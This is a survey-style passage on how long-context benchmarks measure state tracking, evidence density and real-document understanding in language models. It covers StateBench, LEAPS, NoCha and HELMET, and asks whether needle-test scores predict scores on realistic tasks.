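Only the result that a Transformer cannot track swaps depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and the conjecture is that it also contains others.

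Tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A Transformer whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length can solve only problems in TC⁰, so if the two classes differ, it can't track such rearrangements at every length. If the classes are the same, this argument fails, but the other entries in the table still hold.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. Lee (2026) called it the standard conjecture in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* on 18 November. In the same month, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) listed a weaker goal, strong lower bounds for two-layer majority-vote circuits, as a major open problem. One possible route to a proof looks short. Circuits of depth $d$ that check whether a string of $n$ bits has an even number of ones need about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$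 wires, with $c \approx 2.41$. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems checked in August 2026, a bound of the same form for one of the hardest problems in NC¹, with every $c$ above 1, would prove the conjecture.

Even a proof wouldn't apply to a particular log of 1,000 swaps, because it would concern all lengths at once. It also wouldn't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. Lee notes that, in theory, a Transformer can track any finite state if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the input.

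### One item in four versions

Comparing levels is only fair if the texts are otherwise alike. Petty and colleagues therefore derived all four versions of an item from one source, the swap version. Its lines either set a variable to a new number or copy one variable into another, and three copies by way of a scratch variable make a swap. Suppose x holds 4, y holds 9, and a line copies y into x:

| Version | The line becomes |
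|---|---|
| Swap | `x = y` |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` |
| Overwrite | `x = 9` |
| Write once | `x = 4` |

In the top three versions, x goes from 4 to 9, so the variables have the same history and the same final values. The write-once version replaces every assignment with the variable's starting value. All four versions have the same number of variables, with changes in the same positions. Their lengths are similar, with medians between 1,160 and 1,340 tokens.

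The write-once version is very easy because no value changes. Any line that assigns x gives x's final value, so a model could ignore the log after the starting values and still be right every time. Good scores at this level therefore show that a model can find a value that the text repeats, but they provide little evidence that it can track changes.

Each item in the benchmark contains between 11 and about 64,000 assignments. Each item also lists five candidate final states, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 20%.

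### Training small models on the task

Petty and colleagues first trained small models, with 275 million parameters, only on StateBench. The training items had 8 to 256 changes, and the test items had up to 64,000.

The Transformers learned the write-once and overwrite items at the training lengths. Those with a common way of encoding positions worked up to about ten times the training length before failing, while those with no position encoding failed as soon as the items were longer than those in training. On swaps, the Transformers didn't fully learn even the training lengths.

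Both versions of Gated DeltaNet were right at every length on the three lower levels. Both also learned the swaps at the training lengths. Beyond those lengths, the version with β up to 1 failed immediately, while the other kept working up to about ten times the training length. Hybrids of Transformer and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet.

The ranking of designs fits the theory, but two of the failures don't come from limits on what the models can represent. Even a low-precision Transformer can represent the write-once level, and Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can represent swaps at any length. In both cases, training produced a solution that worked only up to a certain length.

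### Pretrained and frontier models

Models trained on ordinary text did worse than the small specialized models. Petty and colleagues tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 and a hybrid version of it, along with several smaller ones. Nearly all did well on write-once items. The two larger models reached only about 90% on overwrite items, and every model got worse as the log grew. All of them performed at chance on swap items, even when the log was short.

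The four frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had a harder format because they had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on write-once and overwrite items. On self-reference and swap items, their accuracy fell as the text got longer and reached chance, which is close to zero in this format, somewhere between 10K and 64K tokens.

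Lee repeated part of this test with 30 items in each condition and recorded how often a model reached its output limit. The standard limit was 16,384 tokens.

| Model, level and length | Right | Hit the limit | Right among finished answers | Right with four times the limit and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, self-reference, 32K | 17 of 30 | 13 | 17 of 17 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, swap, 32K | 4 of 30 | 24 | 3 of 6 | – |
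| GPT-6 Sol, self-reference, 32K | 1 of 30 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap, 32K | 0 of 30 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-reference, 16K | 1 of 30 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swap, 16K | 2 of 30 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Opus 5.5 correctly answered every self-reference item it finished, so its score on these items measures how often it finished within the output limit. The two GPT-6 models usually finished but still gave wrong answers, and more room for output hardly helped them. These two kinds of failure would look the same on a graph of accuracy against length.

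Lee also had the models only list the change on each line, in chunks, while a small program applied the changes in order. All three models then got 29 or 30 of the 30 items right in every condition. So they could read the individual changes but lost track of the state when they had to combine them.

### The same log in other words

StateBench presents each item in six forms with the same underlying changes: code, spreadsheet entries, cubes to paint, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and RULER-style "special magic numbers" scattered among sentences from an essay.

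The pretrained models did much better with the RULER style than with the spreadsheet. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once items in RULER's wording but close to chance on the same items written as spreadsheet entries. In the RULER style, the larger models also handled longer texts and their scores varied less. The reported results for pretrained models use each model's best format, so they are somewhat generous.

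An effect this large could distort comparisons between benchmarks. If one test uses code and another uses people in rooms, their scores could differ because of the wording alone, even with the same density and order.

### A text full of changes can be sparse

A log might contain 1,000 thermostat settings for ten rooms, one per line, each in the form "Set the kitchen to 19 degrees". The task is to give the final setting for each room. Only the last line about each room matters, so the answer depends on ten lines, or 1% of the text. It would still depend on only ten lines if the log had 100,000.

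If the lines are changed to "Turn the kitchen up by 2 degrees", the log looks almost the same, but each line contributes to the answer, so density is 100% at any length.

Petty and colleagues measured this difference as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. The median was 0.08 for both write-once and overwrite items, 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for swaps. In theory, the number of such steps grows in proportion to the length of the log only for self-reference and swaps. For write-once and overwrite items it grows more slowly, so sensitivity approaches zero as the log gets longer.

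Sensitivity is close to density counted in steps instead of tokens. By that measure, an overwrite log is sparse even though every line records a change. Each overwrite added to lengthen the text makes an older line irrelevant, so a benchmark designer could mistake the longer task for a dense one.

Density and order interact here, because the order of the lines can determine which are relevant. Shuffling the "set" log changes the answer because different lines become the last ones for the ten rooms, but shuffling the "turn up" log doesn't, as long as the settings have no upper or lower limit. A reader who starts at the top of the "set" log has to read all of it, while one who starts at the bottom can stop after finding every room once. If the rooms come up at random, that takes about 29 lines on average, whether the log has 1,000 lines or a million.

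StateBench offers some evidence on the separate effects of density and order. Write-once and overwrite items both have a sensitivity of 0.08, but order matters only in overwrite items, and the pretrained models scored lower on those. Some of that drop may be because the write-once version also repeats each value many times. Self-reference and swap items also have nearly the same density, with a sensitivity of about 0.75. Order matters somewhat in self-reference items, because some lines reset a variable, but it matters much more in swap items. The trained Gated DeltaNet models performed perfectly on self-reference items but had limited success on swap items.

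For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the collapse came earlier, between overwriting and self-reference, where sensitivity rises from 0.08 to 0.76. This is consistent with dense tracking being harder than sparse tracking, but self-reference also adds arithmetic, so density isn't the only change.

Swap items with higher sensitivity were harder even for the models that had learned the task. To see which kind of log is more realistic, Petty and colleagues measured the sensitivity of short Python functions from CruxEval, a benchmark of code understanding. The functions clustered at both extremes, with many where almost every step mattered and many where almost none did. Real programs, at least short ones, evidently contain both kinds of tracking.

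### Retrieval, counting and tracking in one small model

StateBench compares four kinds of tracking with each other. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compares tracking with retrieval and aggregation by running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks of equal length, with 30 trials at each length.

| Length | Retrieve four needles | Find the most common words | Follow six dependent steps |
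|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 16K tokens | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| 28K tokens | 30 | 27 | 10 |

The common-words task is by far the densest, yet the model's score on it barely changed. The six steps, similar to those in RULER's tracing task, take up a tiny part of a 28K text, and the model failed that task two times out of three. For this model, using one result to get the next was harder than using most of the text. The drop from 30 to 9 came as the text grew, with the number of steps fixed at six.

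Two larger models from the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, followed the six steps correctly in all 30 trials at every length in the table. The weakness therefore doesn't appear in every model, though 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. The three tasks used different text generators and scoring rules, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

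Verma had to discard an earlier version of the retrieval test. The model had found all the needles 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight, the opposite of what we would expect if more needles made the task harder. The script had placed more of the needles near the end of the text when there were eight, so an effect of placement looked like an effect of number.

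### LEAPS: twelve tasks and thirty models

The strongest models in LEAPS had almost perfect scores on retrieval at 512K tokens. Yen and colleagues built the benchmark's other tasks to find out what such scores leave open. Six of them test state tracking:

- Cups: follow balls as someone swaps the cups that cover them.
- Coins: follow the number of coins in piles as coins come and go and piles change places.
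- Order book: follow buy, sell and cancel orders in a market, then work out what a new order would trade and at what price.
- Model development: read the commands already run in a project with several goals and give a useful next one.
- Code tracking: read a series of real edits to a code repository and write out a few lines as they stand at the end.
- Commit order: find the two neighbouring edits that have changed places.

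The other six test what the paper calls pattern learning, where the model has to infer a tendency from many examples. In one, the model sees hundreds of rock-paper-scissors games and estimates what each player will do next. In another, it reads a chess player's past games and predicts a move. In the rest, it ranks papers to suit a simulated reviewer's taste, forecasts world events, or predicts market movements from either numbers or social media posts.

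#### How sparse the cup task is

Yen and colleagues describe state tracking as computing an answer from the entire context, but their cup task doesn't fit this description. The text follows 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the question is about only one table, so 99% of the swaps are irrelevant. If each line takes about 15 tokens, a 128K-token text contains roughly 8,500 swaps, of which about 85 involve that table.

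The relevant information is sparse and its order matters a great deal, so the task is more like a long chain hidden in distractors than a dense log. A model could in principle pick out the 85 lines and work through only those, but the results below show that few managed to.

#### Scores against naive baselines

For most tasks, Yen and colleagues calculated what a model would score without really reading the text. On Cups the baseline is a random guess, and on Coins it is the assumption that no pile has changed. In an early version of Coins, additions and removals were equally likely, so the piles tended to stay near their starting sizes and a model could score very well by answering "no change". The researchers then gave each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink.

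The 12 tasks use different scales, so the summary below gives scores in standard deviations from the average over all models and lengths from 8K to 128K. Higher scores are better.

| Model | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
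| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking | 0.97 | −0.93 | −0.44 | −1.26 |
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The three commercial models had similar state-tracking scores on the shortest texts, but their scores were far apart on the longest. At 128K tokens, Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse than the baseline, although its retrieval score at that length was nearly perfect. At 512K, even the commercial models were often no better than the baseline on Cups, Coins and the order book. All of these models have newer versions, which may do better.

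The decline in pattern learning is smaller but reveals more about the effect of length itself. A longer text gives the model more examples to learn from, and the model could ignore all but the latest 8K tokens and still do as well as on an 8K text. Extra length should therefore never hurt, except in one task where the reviewer's list of papers to rank also gets longer. Some models did improve at moderate lengths, but most did worse at 128K than at 8K.

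Density is also harder to define when the task is to learn a pattern. Each past game of rock-paper-scissors provides a little information about the player, but no single game is necessary. Such a text counts as dense if a passage is "needed" whenever the answer would be worse without it, but not if a passage is "needed" only when the answer would be impossible without it.

#### Additions, swaps and reversed logs

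In the standard Coins task, about 10% of the changes are swaps and the rest add or remove a coin. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps to 90%, the scores of the four models they tested fell by up to half on short texts. This agrees with StateBench's ranking of swaps as harder than additions. Guessing could explain part of the fall, since assuming that nothing has changed works much less well when whole piles move. At 128K tokens, scores on both versions had fallen to about 60%, which is below the baseline.

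Yen and colleagues also listed the events of the order book from last to first. Most of the models they compared, including Kimi Linear, which has recurrent layers, scored within three points of their normal result. By contrast, going backwards made chains much harder in the thread experiments of Roberts and colleagues. The order book may allow more shortcuts, since a cancellation makes an earlier order irrelevant. But Yen and colleagues' averages across all models and lengths are 42.8% in the normal order and 36.6% in reverse, so direction may matter more than their comparison suggests.

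#### Do the tasks measure different abilities?

Yen and colleagues compared how 23 models ranked on retrieval, state-tracking and pattern-learning tasks at 96K tokens. If these were separate abilities, rankings should be similar across tasks of the same kind but not across tasks of different kinds. Rankings on most of the state-tracking tasks did correlate with one another, as did those on several of the pattern-learning tasks. But rankings on most state-tracking tasks also correlated strongly with those on pattern-learning tasks, so the two groups aren't clearly distinct. Some models are probably better at everything. With 23 models, any correlation below about 0.4 could also be due to chance.

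The ranking of models on Cups did not agree with their ranking on any of the other tests. This may only be because Cups was too hard, since a ranking is mostly noise when most models are guessing. A random guess about which cup a ball is under is right 20% of the time, and the average score on Cups across all models and lengths was 26%.

#### Why thinking models did worse

Several models that write out reasoning scored below their base models, by up to a full standard deviation. Yen and colleagues saw two causes. In state tracking, the models often went through the changes one by one until they ran out of tokens. In pattern learning, they sometimes settled on a rule too early. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, inferred from two market examples that the answer always equalled the last number in the data, and ignored the remaining examples.

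On state tracking, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-35B beat its base model when the text was 8K tokens long (0.97 to 0.46) but fell behind at 16K (−0.23 to 0.29). A written trace of every change fits within the 16K-token limit on reasoning when the text is short, but soon exceeds it as the text gets longer. Doubling the limit to 32K brought no further gains on average, though, so lack of room isn't the whole explanation. The results show that these models used a fixed number of reasoning tokens badly, which doesn't mean that reasoning itself makes tracking worse.

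### Swap logs that a short program can solve

Lee measured how much writing a long log takes, using Korean documents that place five people in five rooms and then list 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, such as "X and Y swapped rooms". There were five documents of each length, and an answer had to place all five people correctly.

At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning alone. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. One of the five documents happened to end with everyone back where they started, so a model that always answered "nobody moved" would also have solved one.

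Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or close to 30 per swap. The theory of reasoning tokens predicts this steady growth for a task where every line matters. At that rate, the 16K reasoning tokens LEAPS allows would be enough for about 590 swaps, and StateBench's longest logs would require nearly two million tokens.

Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was tested on a similar task with rearrangements of five items. On logs with just two changes, it got 3 of 100 right without written reasoning and 96 of 100 when it could write out its steps. No theorem about growing inputs explains a failure at two changes. Without written reasoning, the model usually gave the latest change as the new state, so it may not have been combining the changes at all.

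Lee then solved the same 15 room documents without a language model. A short program used a regular expression (a fixed search pattern) to find the two names on each line, then made the swaps. It got every document right and took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. A high score on such a log is therefore evidence that a model can reliably carry out a long calculation in its own reasoning, but little evidence of how well it understands documents.

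The parser works only because every line has the same form. Lee also collected comments from public issue trackers, where people announce a change in their own words, as in "moving this to the next release". The task was to identify the new value that the tracker recorded. A handwritten parser was right on 4.6% of 500 such comments, and a small language model trained for the task was right on 68.8%. The model did use the comments, since its accuracy fell by 17.4 percentage points when Lee withheld them. But guessing from how often each value occurred in the training projects was right 61.0% of the time, only 7.8 points below the model's accuracy with the comments.

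## Tests on natural documents, and whether needle scores predict them

A script that generates a log of swaps can also record which lines the answer depends on. No such record exists for a novel or an annual report, so someone has to judge how much of the text an answer needs. Most designers of tests on real documents either skip this judgment or use a rough label.

### How much of a book does a summary need?

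Summarizing a book is the usual example of a dense task, but its density depends on whether the text left out of the summary counts as needed. In *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025), GPT-4o summarized novels of about 90,000 tokens in about 618 tokens each. Suppose such a summary makes 30 claims and a reader can check each one against a passage of 500 tokens. Those passages add up to 15,000 tokens, or a sixth of the book, but the writer of the summary had to read the rest to know that these 30 claims were the ones worth including. The density would be about 17% if only the passages that support the claims count as needed, and 100% if the text read to choose those claims also counts.

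Another good summary might pick 30 different events, so no single set of passages is required. A model can also summarize a famous book from what it learned in training, without using the supplied text. ∞Bench, which supplies the novels for summary tasks in both *HELMET* and the Stanford leaderboard, changes the main characters' names to prevent this, but *One Thousand and One Pairs* reports that GPT-4 Turbo recognized the original novels from excerpts and could identify which names had been changed.

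HELMET's results give a rough measure of how much of a document a summary needs. HELMET shortens each document to a chosen length by cutting off the end, but keeps the same reference summary. GPT-4o scored 28.3 on average with the first 8K tokens and 43.2 with up to 128K. The median document has 90K tokens in the legal set and 154K in the set of novels, so less than a tenth of a typical document was enough to reach about two thirds of the 128K score. Openings introduce the main people and the dispute, which may explain much of this. If the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text, the 8K score should have been much lower.

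### Judging a summary

ROUGE, the older way to score a summary, measures how many words the summary shares with a reference summary. Mai and Attia use a version called ROUGE-L for novels on the Stanford leaderboard. In HELMET, GPT-4o's ROUGE-L scores changed by less than two points when the input grew from 8K to 128K tokens, so the scores hardly reflected the additional text.

HELMET therefore has GPT-4o grade the summaries:

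1. It splits the reference summary into single claims and checks how many of them the model's summary supports. This is recall.
2. It checks how many sentences in the model's summary the reference supports. This is precision.
3. It combines the two into an F1 score and multiplies the result by 1 if the summary is fluent or by 0 if it isn't.

On novels, this grader agreed closely with human judges, with a Cohen's κ of 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But it compares the model's summary with a reference, so the model loses points for including a true and important event that the reference leaves out. *LongBench Pro* makes this less likely by using three reference summaries for each document and scoring against the best match.

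*BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) measures the coherence of book summaries without comparing them to a reference summary. The researchers collected people's comments on summaries by GPT-4 and sorted the problems into eight types, such as a character who appears without an introduction. A language model then checks each summary for these problems, and the score is the share of sentences that have none. The model is given only the summary, so a well-written summary of the wrong book would get a high score.

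*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) measured the faithfulness of model-written summaries of 26 recent books. People who had already read the books were hired to check 3,158 claims from the summaries. Faithfulness is a weak measure of how much of a book the model used, since a summary of only the last chapter could be entirely faithful. The readers' comments did suggest that models used the books unevenly, because the summaries tended to give too much weight to the end.

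*Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing record of what the documents contain by using documents written for the test. Each set has about 100 documents on one subject, and the researchers had a language model work each chosen insight into several of them. The model being tested has to summarize the insights that bear on a question and cite the documents that contain each one. Graders can then check coverage and citations against a known list, but the documents are no longer natural. All the models tested in 2024 scored well below 56%, the researchers' estimate of human performance.

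### NoCha: true and false claims about novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* introduced NoCha, a benchmark in which models judge claims about novels as true or false, so there are no summaries to grade. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels they had read, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 and ranging from 49K to 336K tokens. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ in a single respect. In an example on the NoCha website, the true claim is that a character can't work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens, and the false claim is that she can. The object is really a cure for a poison.

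The model reads the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels.

In June 2024, GPT-4o led with 55.8%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. No open model did better than guessing. By February 2025, o1-preview led with 67.4%, according to Pham and colleagues. That model is now several generations old, so current models may do much better.

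The pairs also show that a correct verdict on one claim can be weak evidence that the model understood the event. GPT-4o was no more likely to judge one claim in a pair correctly when it judged the other correctly. It was right about 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones. If its errors were unrelated, it would have judged both correctly in 59% of pairs, slightly more than it did. Since both claims in a pair concern the same event, we might expect a model that understood the event to get both right and one that didn't to get both wrong.

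#### One passage or the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, from eight books, annotators recorded how much of the book someone must read to judge the claims. The last column combines the results of the closed models.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Reasoning over the whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

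People often cite the 18-point gap between the first and last rows as evidence that models are worse at using a whole text than at finding one place in it. The gap is in the expected direction, but the first row is based on only 15 pairs. The type of novel mattered about as much. The same models judged 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, perhaps because general knowledge helps less in an invented world.

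A claim that requires "the whole book" also doesn't necessarily draw on every page. Pham and colleagues had Claude write "book-level" claims by combining two or three events from at least two chapters. Such a claim needs distant passages but may use only a small part of the text. NoCha's annotators chose between three categories and didn't mark the relevant passages, so we know that the evidence for many claims is spread out but not how dense it is.

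Even the claims that take only a sentence or two of the novel to verify were much harder than a needle test, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 100%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since getting 59.8% of pairs right corresponds to getting about 77% of single claims right if errors are independent. Another likely reason is that a sentence in a novel is surrounded by hundreds of others about the same characters.

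#### The same claim with more text around it

Four of the books are collections of short stories, which allowed a more controlled comparison. The models judged the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story (about 21K tokens) and once with the whole collection (about 129K). Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points with the whole collection, while the Gemini models changed little. The needed text was the same in both versions but sparser in the collection, so Claude's drop repeats on natural text what Du and colleagues found when they added filler.

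#### Training on similar claims

Pham and colleagues trained small models on 16,000 claims that Claude had written about older novels, working from chapter outlines a tenth as long as the books. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on new claims of the same kind rose from 27.9% to 76.0%, but on NoCha it rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%. The readers who wrote NoCha's claims often used details that such an outline leaves out, which probably explains why so little of the gain carried over. Claims about a book can therefore be much easier when they are written from a summary.

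### Question sets over reports, code and other documents

LongBench v2 (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used sets of questions about real documents. According to *Flora* (2025), it has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, most of them under 128,000. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and guessing gets 25%. On the questions that fit into 128K tokens, *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 52.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 49.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

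LongBench v2 labels its questions for difficulty and length but not for how much of the text they need. A question can be hard because it requires expert knowledge or a long calculation, even if all the evidence is on one page. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether a model failed to use the text or failed to reason about it.

AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions on sets of real documents such as company reports, with about 100,000 tokens per set. Its question writers had to make sure that no single passage contains the answer. This rules out plain lookup, but the relevant information would still be very sparse for a question that combines three figures from three reports.

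LongBench Pro labels its 1,500 questions by whether they need the full document, and 14 of its 25 task types count as needing it. Language models drafted the questions along with an explanation of how to solve them, and people used the explanations to check whether each question fitted its label. An audit of 300 questions found that 99.3% had the right task, language, length and context label. That is good evidence that people applied the definitions consistently, but the "full" label covers very different tasks. One is to find every spelling mistake in a document. The reader has to check every word, but the answer draws only on the few that are wrong. Another is to rank words by how often they occur, where the answer depends on every occurrence of those words.

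None of these three sets includes a measurement of density. Qin and colleagues measured a median density of 0.66%, so a question about a long real document isn't necessarily dense.

### Agent histories

When a language model works as an agent, its context fills up with its own actions and the output of its tools. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates such histories from a game in which an agent has to identify a hidden Pokémon from its attributes. The agent can search by attribute with a tool, and after a wrong guess the game returns the guessed Pokémon's attributes and how each compares with the target's. The model being tested only reads the record of these games, which is 32K to 4 million tokens long, and answers questions about it.

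The records come in two formats of equal total length. In the concise format, the tool returns only the Pokémon that match all the requested attributes, so a record needs hundreds of rounds to reach that length. In the verbose format, the tool returns a full list for each attribute, so a record has fewer rounds and long blocks of tool output.

Fang and colleagues also calculate what they call adequate context length, the number of tokens a model must go through to find and assemble the evidence for a question. They compute it from the record alone, so it doesn't depend on how well any model does. These are the figures for GPT-4.1 at 128K tokens:

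| Format | Question about | Adequate context length | Share of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | The game's feedback | 536 tokens | 0.4% | 68.2% |
| Concise | The game's feedback | 2,044 tokens | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 tokens | 2.4% | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 tokens | 8.9% | 25.3% |

With total length held constant, accuracy falls as the amount of text needed to answer rises. But questions about tool output differ from questions about feedback, and some ask for exact positions in the log, so it is fairer to compare the two formats on the same kind of question. In both of these comparisons, accuracy is still lower when more text is needed. The number of rounds also differs between the formats, and Fang and colleagues think that following a game over hundreds of rounds is part of what makes the concise format harder for questions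 about feedback.

They call the verbose tool logs dense, meaning that each turn contains a lot of text. Even the densest row is fairly sparse in the sense used here, at 9%. Nearly all of a verbose log is irrelevant to a question about the game's feedback, and GPT-4.1 did best on those questions.

One of the tasks comes closer to requiring the whole text, because the model has to combine all the clues in the record to name the hidden Pokémon. Some clues must be redundant, since learning that the target's speed is above 90 makes an earlier "above 80" useless. The share of the text that matters is therefore uncertain here too. Familiar names also helped GPT-4.1, which got roughly 30% to 40% of these questions right on shorter records, but almost none when Fang and colleagues replaced the names and attributes with codes. As with famous novels, a model can use what it already knows to make up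 for text it hasn't used properly.

### HELMET's comparison of needle scores with other uses

Tests on natural documents are expensive and hard to score, so developers would like to know whether a needle test can replace them. HELMET, the largest attempt to find out, tested 59 models at five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. Its seven categories are recall of planted facts, questions over retrieved passages, answers with citations, ranking of passages by relevance, questions about long documents, summaries, and learning to classify from many labelled examples.

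It then calculated Spearman correlations across 35 instruction-tuned models at 128K. These measure how similarly two tests rank the models, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Predictor | Citations | Passage ranking | Long-document questions | Summaries | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle test | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| RULER needle among distractor needles | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
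| Average of all RULER tasks | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| HELMET's set of recall tasks | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Questions over retrieved passages | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

HELMET concludes that scores on simple synthetic tasks poorly predict performance in real uses. It recommends question answering over retrieved passages for quick checks during development and a range of task categories for a full evaluation.

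The numbers are less clear-cut than that conclusion suggests. A correlation of 0.72 between the plain needle test and summaries is fairly high, and with 35 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. Averaged over the five uses, the correlation is 0.78 for retrieved passages and 0.77 for the recall set, which is no real difference. HELMET also selected its recall tasks partly for their correlation with realistic ones, which gives the recall set an advantage in this comparison.

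The 0.87 is surprising because finding one needle among similar needles is about as sparse as a task can be, yet it predicted how models ranked on summarization almost as well as tasks with retrieved passages did. The presence of similar needles seems to matter more than the amount of text needed. Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the plain test, which left little to rank, and adding distractors spread the scores out.

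Learning from examples had the weakest correlations with the other tasks, including 0.38 with summarization, although both draw on large parts of the text. If density were the main difference among the tasks, scores on these two should have correlated more strongly.

### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation compares rankings and leaves out the level of the scores. *One Thousand and One Pairs* sets RULER scores beside NoCha scores for five models to show that success on one doesn't carry over to the other:

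| Model | RULER, 128K | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% |

The levels are far apart, but the order is identical. RULER would have told a developer which of these models to choose for NoCha and would have badly misled anyone who took 94.4% as the chance that the model understands a novel. (The bottom three score below guessing, so their order on NoCha means little.)

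#### A general difference in quality

Better models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose that a share $h_1$ of the variation between models on one test comes from general quality, a share $h_2$ on the other, and that the rest is unrelated. The correlation between the tests is then

$$r = \sqrt{h_1 h_2}$$

If both shares are 80%, the correlation is 0.8, even though the tests have no special ability in common. Including both tiny and very large models makes the shares bigger. HELMET's correlation of 0.85 between recall and summaries therefore doesn't show that summarizing depends on recall, and the overlapping rankings in LEAPS have the same weakness.

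One remedy is to compare models of similar strength. HELMET's main chart gives scores for 22 instruction-tuned models at 128K tokens. Calculated from those scores, the correlation between recall and summaries is about 0.60 across all 22 models, but only about 0.06 among the 14 that score above 80% on recall. ProLong, a small open model, scores 98.8% on recall and 29.2 on summaries, while a GPT-4o version scores 82.4% on recall and 43.6 on summaries. Recall separated the models that could handle 128K tokens from those that couldn't, but it didn't help rank the capable ones on summaries.

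Among the same 14 models, scores on questions over retrieved passages correlate with summarization scores at about 0.68. This supports HELMET's recommendation better than its published averages do. The exact values aren't reliable, because 14 models is a small sample and several belong to the same families, but the difference between the two predictors is large. That difference matters more now than in 2024, because nearly all leading models are in the range where recall no longer distinguishes them.

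Another remedy is to subtract what a model can do on short texts. *100-LongBench* (2025) takes a model's average score at lengths such as 2K, 4K and 6K tokens as its base ability $B$ and converts its score $S_l$ at a longer length $l$ into

$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - B}{B}$$

A model that falls from 80% to 60% gets −0.25, while one that falls from 50% to 45% gets −0.10 and counts as better at handling length, even though its answers are worse at both lengths. A model that guesses at every length gets a perfect 0 because its score doesn't fall. The measure is most useful next to the raw score.

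### Newer studies

*CoPE* (2026), which compares position-encoding methods, supports HELMET's view. Every method scored nearly perfectly on two of RULER's needle tasks from 8K to 64K tokens, but the methods differed clearly on realistic tasks. On a number-finding task from ∞Bench, every method stayed near 35% from 8K to 256K. When every method scores about the same on a test, the scores can't predict which will do better on realistic tasks.

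Results from Xiao and colleagues seem to contradict HELMET. They built five synthetic tests and compared scores on them with the average score on three realistic benchmarks, including LongBench v2, at up to 128K tokens. Their needle test had a correlation of 0.95 with that average. The correlation was 0.94 for both a version with misleading needles and a test that requires calculations with several retrieved values. It was only 0.17 for Oolong's synthetic half, the densest test in the comparison.

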